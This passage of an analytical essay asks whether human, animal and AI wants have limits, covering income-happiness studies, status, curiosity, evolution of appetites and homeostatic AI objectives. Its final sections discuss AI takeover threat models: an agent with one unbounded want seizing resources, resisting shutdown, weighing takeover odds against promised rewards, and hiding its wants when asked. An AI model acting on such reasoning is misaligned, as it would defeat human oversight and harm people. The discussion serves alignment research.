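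Journal reviewers objected, correctly, that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. Someone who owns all ten can't report wanting an eleventh, so unfulfilled wants on this list would fall as income rises even if wants had no limit. But as Bain replies, Easterlin's result depends on the same list. The surveys also contained broader questions that avoid the problem, and only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

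According to Bain, reviewers also argued that insatiable wants are a founding principle of economics, which only very strong evidence could overturn. He replies that they never named any evidence for it, and that one editor, a professor of economics, told him hardly any economists believe it literally. The editor's remark is reasonable, because the economic principle of scarcity requires only that people want more than they have. For example, someone who would be content with $10 million still wants more money on almost any salary.

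Neither analysis settles whether a person's target rises with income, because both compare richer people with poorer people instead of following the same people as their incomes change. Experiments that change how wealthy people believe they are come closer. *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020) found a stronger desire for wealth and status among people of higher social class, and also among people whom the researchers had led to see themselves as upper-class. This is some evidence that the target rises, but it fits badly with the finding that people with higher incomes have fewer unfulfilled wants, unless the two findings concern different kinds of wants. A person can run out of cars and holidays to want, while the desire for wealth as a mark of position is one of Keynes's relative needs.

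### Working for more than they can use

Asking people what they want can't reveal whether they habitually carry on after they have it. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) looked for this habit in the laboratory. For five minutes, participants could listen to piano music or press a key to interrupt it with a noise like wood being sawn. Enough presses earned them a chocolate. In the next five minutes they could eat the chocolates, but they had to leave behind any they didn't eat. They knew these rules from the start. Bownds (2013), in a blog post also titled *Overearning*, quotes the researchers' description of the instructions, which told participants that their only objective was "to make themselves as happy as possible".

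In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues, some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 presses, and others for every 120. The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned 2.5. That is about 214 presses for the high earners and 300 for the low earners. The researchers describe the two groups as working about the same amount, which slightly overstates the similarity, since the high earners pressed over a quarter less. But they still pressed well beyond the 86 times needed to earn the chocolates they ate.

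*High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The most common answer was four, so four seem to have been enough. But someone who wasn't sure how many they would want still had a reason to earn a few extra, just as people save for an uncertain future.

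A second experiment suggests that uncertainty is not the main explanation. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates, and all the jokes they had earned were then shown on a screen within three minutes, so if they earned too many, the jokes went by too fast to enjoy. The best number averaged 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 when left to themselves, but only 6.9 if the researchers first asked them to think about how many they wanted, even though the question gave them no new information about jokes. This second group was also happier at the end.

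In a third experiment, some participants learned when they earned their twelfth chocolate that they couldn't earn any more. They were happier than participants without a cap. They could keep listening to the noise but listened to less of it, so the participants without a cap were evidently not pressing the key for enjoyment.

Hsee and colleagues call this pattern mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. Similarly, Muraven's account of moderation holds that people stop an activity because of fatigue rather than satiety. When each press earns little, people tire before they have enough, but when it earns a lot, they keep going long after they have enough. The participants' appetite for chocolate was limited throughout, but the limit had little influence on how much they earned because they didn't think about it. This is a difficulty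 for Premise 2, according to which limited needs keep behaviour moderate.

Hsee says only that the result may apply outside the laboratory. A person with a job can save the money, leave it to their children or enjoy the work. Still, Keynes described a similar character ninety years ago, the "purposive" man, who cares more about the remote results of his actions than the actions themselves. Keynes expected many such people to keep pursuing wealth blindly even after everyone had enough.

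### Income and happiness

If money stopped making people happier at some income, that income would be a natural candidate for a best amount. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that average happiness rose with household income until somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, and then levelled off. They used more than 450,000 answers to an American survey that asked whether people had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off among 33,391 employed Americans, whom he had prompted on their phones at intervals to rate how they felt at that moment, from "very bad" to "very good".

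The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers conclude that happiness levels off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Among the happiest 30%, it rises faster above that income. They think the 2010 survey missed this because its questions could distinguish only among unhappy people. A fairly happy person and a delighted one would both have answered yes.

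On average, happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income:

happiness = a + b ln(income)

Here a and b are constants and b is positive, so each doubling of income goes with the same gain in happiness. Median happiness was about 5 points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four doublings, so each goes with a gain of a little over 1 point. An extra $1,000 goes with a tenth as much added happiness for someone on $200,000 as for someone on $20,000. The curve shows diminishing returns, but the gain never reaches zero, so there is no best income.

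Even the exception for unhappy people is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that income. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a straight line fit about as well as a curve that flattens. Few people in the sample earned more than $200,000, so it can't show much about higher incomes.

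Killingsworth has since compared the sample with earlier surveys of the very rich. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that millionaires and billionaires were happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. People on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. These ratings are of life as a whole, and the wealthy groups weren't asked how they felt from moment to moment.

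None of these studies shows that money causes the difference, since happiness may help people earn more, or something else may cause both. The link is also weak. In Killingsworth's data, the correlation between income and average happiness is 0.09. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

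Happiness is also a poor guide to what people want. Most of Bain and Bongiorno's respondents chose a limited prize, although the happiness data don't show that a larger one would have left them worse off. Hsee's participants, by contrast, worked for chocolate that brought them no pleasure. So people may not want unlimited money even if happiness keeps rising with income, and they may keep earning money that doesn't make them happier.

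The evidence suggests that most people want a limited amount of money, though often a very large one, and that a minority may want it without limit. Habit probably explains some of the work people do beyond what they need. The evidence that the amount people want rises with their income is mixed, and is strongest where money buys status.

### Status

Income affects happiness partly through comparison with other people. In studies from England, Denmark and the United States, people were more satisfied if they earned more than others in their area. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) argues that many countries have grown richer without growing happier because nobody's standing changes when everyone's income rises together.

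Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. They distinguish it from wealth, and from power, which can compel people who feel no respect. They conclude from their review that the desire for status meets four conditions for a fundamental motive: it has lasting effects on well-being and health, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it isn't merely a means to something else such as being liked, and it occurs across cultures, ages and both sexes. In one set of studies, business students' well-being rose or fell after graduation according to whether their new colleagues respected them more or less than their classmates had. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected was associated with greater well-being everywhere.

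But a fundamental motive can still be satiable. Hunger meets all four conditions, yet a person stops eating after a meal. The review addresses whether status has a best amount only in passing, while discussing why people of high status react so strongly to threats. For example, the students whose dormitory-mates respected them most released the most cortisol, a stress hormone, when they had to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of others.

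Anderson and colleagues suggest that gaining status might strengthen the desire for it. They cite an experiment in which Blader and Chen told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants cared more than the others about whether the other side respected them. In an experiment by Robb Willer, people played a game in which they could contribute to a group fund. Those told that the group thought highly of them then gave more, while those told that it thought only moderately well of them gave less.

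These results show that people care more about status once they have some, but this doesn't mean they want more of it, since a person who has just gained respect also has more to lose. Pettit, Yong and Spataro, also cited in the review, found that people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. Someone who defends a newly reached level behaves like a regulator whose target has moved up. If the appetite had no limit, further gains would be just as attractive as before. The experiments therefore fit a rising target better than a limitless want, but none lasted long enough to show whether the target keeps rising.

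Relative wants can also produce endless growth even when each person's want is limited. Suppose two neighbours start with 100 each, and each wants to be 10% ahead of the other. The first aims for 110 and stops there. The second now needs 121, which sends the first to 133, and after ten such steps the leader has about 259. Each would be content with a fixed amount if the other stayed put, so a researcher who studied only one of them would find a modest want with a clear target. Keynes's remark that relative needs rise with the general level is probably best read this way.

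The desire for power seems to vary more from person to person than the desire for status. According to Anderson and colleagues, some people want power and others actively avoid it, whereas the desire for respect is nearly universal. They suggest this may be because people approve more of winning admiration than of forcing one's will on others, or because status lasts longer, since people give it freely, while rivals can band together to depose someone powerful.

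### Curiosity

Wanting to know a particular thing differs from wanting something new. Someone who can't remember an actor's name wants one fact and is satisfied on hearing it. Someone who is bored on a train will look at almost anything. In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein explained curiosity about a particular thing as a response to a gap between what a person knows and what they want to know. This has the same form as a drive such as hunger, with missing knowledge in place of missing food.

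In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues gave people trivia questions and asked how curious they were about each answer and how confident they were of knowing it. People were most curious when they were moderately confident, and less curious when they had no idea or were almost certain. In a further experiment, people had to spend some of a limited supply of tokens, or wait, to see an answer. The more curious they were, the more willing they were to do so. Since people who are certain of an answer have little curiosity about it, the desire to know a particular answer naturally ends when they learn it.

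Answering one question can open new gaps in knowledge, though. Loewenstein used the example of learning the capitals of the fifty American states. Someone who knows three is likely to focus on the three they know, while someone who knows 47 is likely to focus on the three they don't and be more curious about them. Anyone who learns all fifty can move on to the capitals of other countries. So although curiosity about a single question has a limit, curiosity about a subject looks more like a target that rises as people learn more.

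Wittmann, Daw and colleagues studied how novelty itself attracts people in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008). Volunteers chose repeatedly among pictures, each of which had its own hidden chance of paying out money. The researchers had familiarized them with some of the pictures beforehand. Familiarity did not affect the chance of a payout, yet the volunteers were more likely to try pictures they had never seen. The new pictures gave them nothing extra to learn about payouts, because the familiar pictures' chances were just as unknown at first.

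Wittmann and colleagues think the brain uses novelty as a rough sign that an option is uncertain and might be better than the known ones. On this view, people who seek novelty are searching for something other than novelty itself. Like Barto and Sutton's learner, they could keep searching indefinitely, even if there is a best amount of what they are looking for.

Of these wants, novelty seeking is the most likely to have no limit. Each picture stops being new after a few looks, but people then want to see another. The experiment can't show whether people eventually have enough of new things, because it measured which pictures they chose, not when they would have preferred to stop looking. Butler's monkeys were still working for their view of the laboratory after many days, but this doesn't show that they could never have enough in one sitting, since hunger also returns every day.

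## Why natural selection produced appetites with and without limits

Natural selection produced both hunger, which ends with a meal, and the wish for higher status than one's neighbours, which may never end. It favours fitness, an organism's success in leaving descendants relative to others, and more descendants always mean greater fitness, however many an organism already has. If two lineages start out equally common and one leaves 1% more surviving young in each generation, it will outnumber the other by about 145 to 1 after 500 generations, and the advantage will matter as much in the last generation as in the first.

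Regulation spreads only where it helps an organism leave descendants. A bird that lays five eggs and raises four chicks does better than one that lays nine and can feed only three. In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack proposed that this is why birds lay fewer eggs than they could. The bird appears to have a notion of "enough" because a moderate clutch produces the most surviving young.

*Evolution of the control of food intake* treats eating the same way. Food supports survival, growth and reproduction, but eating more also raises the risk of obesity, encounters with predators, and oxidative damage (chemical damage from burning fuel). Fitness is highest where the benefits and harms balance, so there can be a best amount of food even though more fitness is always better.

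### What selection favours and what animals want

Natural selection need not produce animals that want as many descendants as possible. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An animal inherits wants and habits that helped its ancestors reproduce, and it acts on them whether or not they still have that effect. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of sexual desire, which encouraged reproduction until people invented contraception. People who use contraception still feel the desire, and few of them regard having fewer descendants as a failure.

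An organism can even behave sensibly without wanting anything. *Utility and rational decision-making* (Wahde, 2007) describes *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled creature that attaches itself to a rock and sweeps food into its mouth. If something noxious drifts past, it usually turns away first, then reverses the beating of its hairs, then contracts, and finally lets go of the rock. Each response uses more energy than the one before. A simple model reproduces this behaviour by giving feeding a constant score, letting the score of each escape response build up with exposure, and always selecting the response with the highest score. *Stentor* has no nervous system, so it can't be weighing its prospects of reproduction.

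Natural selection has no upper target, but it can still produce animals with limited wants, so the lack of a target is not evidence for Klopf's view that animals seek a maximum. The question is under what conditions selection produces limited wants.

### Why costs rise steeply away from a set point

The behavioural biologists Richard Sibly and David McFarland gave part of the answer in *On the Fitness of Behavior Sequences* (1976). They treated an animal's distance from its best internal state as a cost, and derived the shape of that cost from the risk of death. If m(x) is the risk of dying per day at a distance x from the optimum, the chance of surviving T days is

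survival = exp(−∫ m(x) dt)

where the integral runs from day 0 to day T. Survival is most likely when the integral is smallest, so the risk acts as a cost that the animal pays at every moment, and the costs add up over its life.

To see why the harm rises steeply, suppose an animal dies if a variable goes more than 4 units above or below its optimum. Each day a random disturbance moves the variable, typically by about 1 unit (the standard deviation of a bell curve). If the animal survives, the variable returns to where it was before the disturbance.

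| Usual distance from the optimum | Chance of dying each day | Chance of surviving 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 96% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.6% |

The first unit of distance from the optimum adds about an eighth of a percentage point to the daily risk, and the third adds almost 14 points. Any smooth curve is close to a parabola near its lowest point, so squared distance is a fair approximation of the risk for small deviations. For larger deviations in this example, the risk rises faster than squared distance. Wahde notes that McFarland later used quadratic cost functions to choose between behaviours in robots.

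Keramati and Gutkin offer another way to derive the same shape. They point out that drive can be read as the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an organism in a given state. If an animal's temperature follows a bell curve over its life, drive is then a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from the average temperature.

The table also gives an evolutionary reason to balance several needs. An animal that is 2 units short of water and has enough food has a 2.3% chance of dying that day. If it is 1 unit short of each, and the risks are independent, its chance of dying is about 0.27%, roughly an eighth as high. Selection should therefore favour animals that attend to their most urgent need first, which is how Pihlakas wants his agents to behave.

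Survival alone doesn't explain where every set point lies, though. If body temperature only had to stay as far as possible from dangerous cold and heat, the best target would be about 33°C, midway between Cannon's figures of 24 and 42°C. The actual target is much closer to the upper limit, so the extra warmth must bring some benefit that outweighs the danger. That benefit is probably the ability to stay active, which Bernard emphasized.

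### When an appetite needs no internal stop

The derivation applies to variables that can kill an animal by going either too high or too low. If an animal never gets enough of something to be harmed by it, there is little selection for a mechanism that makes it stop. Suppose overeating would reduce an animal's number of offspring by a tenth, but only one animal in 10,000 ever finds enough food to overeat. A perfect safeguard against overeating would raise the average number of offspring by 0.001%. If the safeguard also reduced that average by 0.01% in other ways, for instance by sometimes ending a meal too early, selection would remove it.

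Cattle show what can happen when a scarce nutrient becomes plentiful. Grass is bulky and low in starch, so a cow's stomach fills before she has eaten a dangerous amount of starch. If she breaks into a grain store, she can eat enough to acidify her rumen, the large fermenting chamber of the stomach. *The Merck Veterinary Manual* describes this condition, grain overload, as frequently fatal. Cattle have a mechanism that ends a meal, but it evolved on less concentrated food.

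When animals compete, there may be no best amount of a trait or resource. Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue in *Biological welfare economics* that natural selection shaped all human emotions to serve relative reproductive success, which depends on what rivals have. In *Social Status and Mating Activity in Elephant Seals* (1969), Le Boeuf and Peterson found that about 4% of the males in a Californian colony did more than four fifths of the mating. A male large enough to win one year may lose the next to a larger one, so no particular size is enough. Growth also has drawbacks, which is why seals don't grow forever, but those drawbacks are separate from the advantage of being larger.

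Selection can respond to this kind of competition without giving an animal a limitless appetite, because a limited appetite whose target keeps moving could have much the same effect.

### How limited happiness can produce endless effort

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) explain why natural selection might favour a target that shifts. They treat happiness as a tool for comparing options. In their example, a forager looking for fruit can see which trees are laden and where the dangers are. No inherited instruction could contain this information, so it works better for her to feel rewarded by the fruit she collects and to choose the tree herself.

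A brain can produce only so much happiness or misery, so Rayo and Becker limit happiness to a scale from 0 to 1. The forager also can't tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount.

Suppose the harvests in a forager's lifetime range from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, and her happiness rises evenly from 0 to 1 across that range. A tree that yields 100 pieces on average and one that yields 120 differ by only 0.02 in the happiness they give her. If she can't notice differences smaller than 0.05, she chooses between the two trees at random.

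Now suppose that she feels 0 after any harvest below 120 and 1 after any harvest of 120 or more. Luck makes each harvest vary, with a standard deviation of 20. The better tree gives her a 50% chance of feeling 1 and the worse tree a 16% chance, a difference of 0.34, which she notices easily. Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, a single step of this kind is the best possible scale. As the forager's perception becomes sharper, the best position for the step approaches the expected harvest from the best choice.

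In a good year, when the two trees yield 500 and 520, a step in happiness at 120 is useless because both trees exceed it, so the step has to move to 520. A forager who always picks the best tree is therefore happy about half the time in both good and bad years, and only luck determines when.

The threshold should use whatever information best predicts her harvest. If her circumstances change slowly, that is her last harvest, so she gets used to what she has. If everyone shares the same weather, it is the average harvest of her peers, so she compares herself with them. When both apply, the threshold ŷ at time t is

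ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + (ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁)

where y is her own harvest and ȳ the average of her peers. If she collected 100 last time and the average has since risen by 15, she needs 115 to be happy. A harvest of 110 disappoints her although it is better than her last. By the same formula, peers who have always been richer don't make her unhappy, because only the change in their harvest counts.

Within a single day, the forager's happiness is a bounded objective because fruit beyond the threshold adds nothing, but over a lifetime she keeps striving however much she has collected. An agent would behave similarly if its designer set a maximum score but let its target follow its past results.

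Rayo and Becker assume that more fruit always helps the forager leave descendants, so their model can't be evidence that it does. The moving threshold depends on both of the brain's limits. If the forager could feel unlimited happiness or notice even the smallest difference, a fixed scale that rose with the harvest would guide her just as well. The abrupt step is a simplification. If extreme happiness and misery strain the body, the best scale is a smooth S-shaped curve around the same reference point.

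A forager who foresaw the reset might also hold back today to keep tomorrow's threshold low. Rayo and Becker suggest that she may not foresee it, and cite evidence that people underestimate how far they will adapt. Alternatively, her threshold may depend on what she could have collected, in which case holding back wouldn't lower it.

### Simulated agents that are never satisfied for long

Moving targets may also help an animal learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with reinforcement-learning agents that searched a grid for food. The researchers judged each agent by how much food it found, but the agent learned from a different signal:

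signal = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, 1 at the food and 0 at most other squares. Q is what the agent had learned to expect from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level that Dubey and colleagues chose. The weights determine how much the agent responds to the food, to its expectations and to its aspirations. For each kind of grid, the researchers searched for the settings that got the agent the most food. The table gives average scores on a grid of 49 squares. The trials differed in length, so only scores within a row are comparable.

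| Task | Food only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the food and stay there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Start again from a random square after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Find the food again each time it moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspiration helped because it lowered the value the agents gave to squares where they had found nothing. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a signal of −0.9, so the agent prefers an unvisited square, which starts at 0. An agent that responded only to food had no reason to prefer new squares until it found food.

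The food-only agent's contentment made it slow to adapt when the food moved. In a simplified version with four squares, its estimate of the value of the food's location rose toward 100. After the food had gone, the agent kept returning to the empty square while that estimate slowly fell. An agent with aspirations valued the same location at no more than 5, and one with both aspirations and expectations at about 1, so they soon looked elsewhere.

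Dissatisfaction didn't always help. If the aspiration level was below zero, an agent could be content with empty squares and never find the food. If it was too high, everything looked bad. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, some agents with aspirations began to avoid the food because reaching it sent them back to squares they had learned to dislike. Adding expectations prevented this and raised the average score from 103 to 130. If the signal counts as happiness, which Dubey and colleagues admit is a very simple definition, the most successful agents were moderately unhappy.

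These results support the idea that discontent can be useful, but the comparison somewhat favours the agents with aspirations. They had an extra setting that the researchers could tune to each grid, while the other agents explored only by occasional random moves. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward at every step also doesn't change the best long-run policy, so a fixed aspiration level affects only how an agent learns. As in Rayo and Becker's model, none of the agents could ever have enough, because more was always better by assumption.

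### What stops an animal from outside

Many of the limits on animals come from their bodies and surroundings rather than their goals. An animal with a full stomach has to digest its food before it can eat another full meal, and its muscles tire. A cheetah gains little from killing three gazelles at once because the meat rots. An animal that feeds for longer gives predators more time to find it, and one that claims more territory has a longer border to defend against rivals. An animal can also leave little of what it gained to its young when it dies.

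Even animals that reproduce slowly can multiply to enormous numbers. An elephant carries a single calf for about 22 months, but Charles Darwin calculated in later editions of *On the Origin of Species* that one pair could have nearly 19 million living descendants after 750 years. Elephant populations stay far smaller than this because so many elephants die or fail to breed.

These outside limits can hold a whole population steady without any animal aiming at that result. *The dynamics of starvation and recovery* (2016) models a population in which well-fed animals breed and undernourished ones don't. As numbers grow, food runs short and breeding slows, and the population typically settles at a steady level. This level is a settling point, like the one proposed for body weight.

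### What happens when a restraint disappears

We can learn how much a restraint matters by seeing what animals do without it. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, which had plenty of lichen and no wolves. *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports that the herd grew by an average of 32% a year, to about 6,000 by 1963. By then the reindeer had stripped the lichen, and adults weighed about 40% less than they had in 1957. Almost all of them died the following winter, and by 1966 fewer than 50 were left.

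The island had plenty of food and no wolves, so Klein's figures can't separate the two causes. Each reindeer still had a normal appetite and stopped grazing when it was full. This didn't prevent the herd from growing two-hundredfold, because no reindeer regulated the herd's size.

Great tits responded much more mildly to the loss of a predator. Fat helps a small bird survive a winter night but makes it slower to escape a hawk. In *Predation Risk and the Cost of Being Fat* (1995), Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins reported that the tits were heavier during the years when sparrowhawks had disappeared, and lighter again once the hawks returned. The birds apparently carry as much fat as is safe, and without hawks that amount was higher but still limited. An outside threat thus influences the birds' target weight, so set points and circumstances aren't fully separate explanations. Speakman has suggested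 that something similar happened in human evolution. In his account, once our ancestors could fend off predators, selection no longer kept the upper limit on body weight low, and the limit drifted upward in some families.

Predators sometimes kill far more than they can eat. In *Surplus Killing by Carnivores* (1972), Hans Kruuk described a dark, stormy night in the Serengeti when spotted hyenas killed 82 gazelles, which seemed unable to flee, and ate only a small part of the meat. Kruuk concluded that a full stomach probably stops carnivores from searching for prey, but doesn't stop them from killing prey within reach. Sated hyenas seldom meet gazelles that can't run away, so their killing usually looks moderate.

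Labradors can be used to test what an internal limit on appetite does. Raffan, Dennis and colleagues found in *A Deletion in the Canine POMC Gene* (2016) that nearly a quarter of pet Labradors lack part of a gene for hormones that reduce hunger. These dogs weighed about 2 kg more for each faulty copy, and their owners described them as keener on food. The deletion was much more common among assistance dogs, perhaps because dogs motivated by food are easier to train. A weaker limit on appetite does less harm to an assistance dog than it would to a wild animal, because a person controls how much the dog eats.

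Dogs with the deletion can still feel full. Dittmann, Lakatos and colleagues (2024) offered Labradors one can of food after another until they refused more, and those with the deletion ate no more than the others. A few hours after breakfast, however, they showed more interest in a sausage sealed in a box, and they burned about a quarter less energy at rest. Several signals evidently control a dog's eating, and losing one made these dogs hungrier between meals but didn't keep them from stopping once they were full. The rats that ate almost continuously while their stomachs were drained had lost far more of the feedback.

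Premise 2, that regulation keeps animals' behaviour moderate, therefore holds mainly for what an animal takes into its own body. Regulation explains much less about how many animals there are, how many other animals they kill or how much territory they hold. In these respects, wolves, hunger and prey that could run away were usually the main limits on the reindeer and the hyenas. When those limits were missing, the animals' set points did little to replace them.

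## Whether an agent with limited needs behaves within limits

Premise 3 is that any agent with regulated objectives will act within limits. Yet hyenas killed 82 gazelles in one night, and reindeer overgrazed St Matthew Island, even though their appetites were limited. The premise can fail if one of the agent's wants has no limit, if a limited need requires very large reserves, or if the agent passes its work to a helper that doesn't share its restraint.

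### One unlimited want among many limited ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the book's online supplement, they consider whether such an AI might get what it wants and then leave people alone. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land stockpiles oxygen. The same diver would probably take an easy chance to become much richer or to improve the world, and then take the next one. A person with both limited and unlimited wants is insatiable overall. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a great many wants, and just one unlimited want would give it a use for every resource it could get.

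A small example shows how this works. Suppose an agent divides a resource, such as electricity, between a regulated need h, with a target of 10 units, and a faint want s that has no upper limit. Its score is

V = −(h − 10)² + 0.01 ln(1 + s)

The logarithm gives the faint want diminishing returns. With 5 units of electricity, the agent uses them all on the need, because the fifth unit improves the score by 11 if it goes to the need and by 0.007 if it goes to the faint want. With 1,000 units, the agent puts 10 into the need and about 990 into the faint want, even though the first 10 add 100 to the score and the other 990 add 0.07. Anyone who had watched this agent only when electricity was scarce would have thought it was a pure regulator.

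So far the agent has paid nothing to use the electricity. If each unit costs it c in effort, and it can have as many units as it likes, it stops when the next unit is worth less than c:

s = 0.01/c − 1

| Cost per unit | Units spent on the faint want |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 9,999 |

The agent's objective is the same in every row. It behaves like a regulator when acting takes a lot of effort and pursues the faint want on a large scale when acting takes little. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point about people in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement. When someone claims to have no vast ambitions, they ask whether a reliable genie could talk that person into wiping out malaria. People can also get more done with the same effort as they become smarter and richer. A weak agent's moderation is therefore poor evidence of how the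 same agent would behave if it became more capable.

Pihlakas wants agents to have many goals, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that more goals make the problem worse, because each added goal could be one the agent can't fully satisfy. If each goal independently has a 99% chance of being limited, the chance that all of them are limited is about 90% for an agent with 10 goals and 37% for one with 100. Pihlakas is right that having several unmet goals stops an agent from concentrating on one of them. But goals that the agent has already met don't compete for its attention, however many there are.

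### Which of Pihlakas's replies change the result

Pihlakas accepts that some objectives may be unbounded, and *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* lists combining bounded and unbounded objectives among its open problems. His main reply is that unmet needs outweigh open-ended gains, because the penalty for an unmet need grows with the square of the shortfall, while open-ended gains have diminishing returns. This is clearly true in the example, where letting the need fall one unit short loses the agent 1 point, and gaining 1 point from the faint want would take about 3 × 10⁴³ units.

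This reply settles what the agent does first, but it doesn't limit how much the agent does in total. Once the agent has spent 10 units on the need, the penalty is zero, and it still spends the other 990 units on the faint want.

The result does change if using resources for the faint want would itself leave a need unmet. Pihlakas suggests giving agents objectives such as not harming their human operators. Suppose people own 500 of the 1,000 units, and taking t of them lowers the agent's score by t². The agent already has 490 units for its faint want, so one more would add only about 0.00002, and it takes just a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI would have to give up a little to leave people alone, so it would need some reason to do so. A very slight reason is enough in this example, but the designer still has to supply it, because a target for electricity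 doesn't include any concern for the people who own it.

Pihlakas also argues that an objective should penalize excess. The formula already penalizes an excess of h, but that doesn't limit s. Penalizing an excess of s works much better. If the designer subtracts 0.0001s² from the score, the agent stops at about 6.6 units, even if a billion are available for free. If the penalty is a thousand times weaker, the agent stops at about 223 units.

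A penalty of this kind limits the unlimited want, so the designer has to know that the want exists. Wants that arise by accident during training won't have penalties attached. Pihlakas has suggested a general penalty for excessive optimization, which might reduce some harms that nobody has identified, but it would have to cover whatever resource an accidental want used.

Even an agent whose wants all have limits may want a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that would be content with a few solar systems. It could get them without wiping out humanity, but the simplest way would be to extract the Earth's resources until nobody could live here, and an AI that didn't care about people might not look for another way. It might also see people as a threat, since they could build a rival AI. Such an agent might resist shutdown so that it could guard a target forever after reaching it.

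### Giving an AI the cheap things it wants

Someone else can also meet an agent's limited needs. Some of an AI's unintended wants, such as wanting a high score on every task, may take little to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy these wants as long as the AI remains useful and they don't catch it behaving dangerously. The essay compares such wants to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but would drive almost anyone to lie or steal if they had no honest way to eat.

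The proposal gives an agent with limited needs a reason to cooperate. Suppose developers promise an AI 99% of the most it could want, and the AI is 90% sure they will keep the promise. Cooperating is then worth about 0.89 to it, on a scale where getting everything is worth 1. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should attempt one only if it is more than 89% sure of success. Developers can't make this offer to an agent that mainly wants something without limit, because nobody can supply 99% of an unlimited amount.

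The arrangement becomes weaker as the AI becomes more capable, since its chance of success may eventually exceed any such threshold. The essay also accepts the objection about mixed motivations. If 90% of an AI's motivation is for things that are easy to provide and 10% is for power, satisfying the 90% leaves the AI driven mostly by its desire for power. Similarly, people who hate their government have more time to organize a rebellion when they aren't looking for food. But a satisfied AI would at least have something to lose if developers caught it.

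Developers would first have to find out what an AI wants. The essay describes a trial with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity with another $5 for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. It generally denied having hidden wants of this kind, as a model without them would, but a model that had them might also deny them if it thought that admitting to them would count against it.

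### Reserves against an uncertain future

An animal that needs only one meal at a time may still want a very large store of food. In *Coadaptations of the Clark's Nutcracker and the Piñon Pine* (1977), Vander Wall and Balda estimated that each bird in a flock of nutcrackers buried 22,000 to 33,000 pine seeds in one autumn, which held two to three times the energy it needed for the winter. The surplus makes sense because winters vary, other animals steal seeds, and birds don't find every seed they bury.

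The urge to store food can be separate from hunger. Bartness and Clein (1994) found that Siberian hamsters deprived of food hoarded more when it returned but ate little more than usual. A researcher who measured only their meals would have missed most of their response. Uncertainty can have a similar effect without deprivation. In *Energetic Reserves of Marsh Tits* (1992), Hurly reported that the birds built up larger reserves when their food supply varied.

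To see how large a reserve can become, suppose an agent would lose 1,000 points if it ran out of supplies, and that keeping each day's worth in reserve costs c. If p(n) is the risk of running out with n days in reserve, the agent chooses n to minimize

expected cost = 1,000 × p(n) + c × n

The answer depends on how quickly a larger reserve reduces the risk.

| Cost of each day's reserve | Days stored if each extra day halves the risk | Days stored if the risk is 1/n |
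|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 29 | 31,623 |

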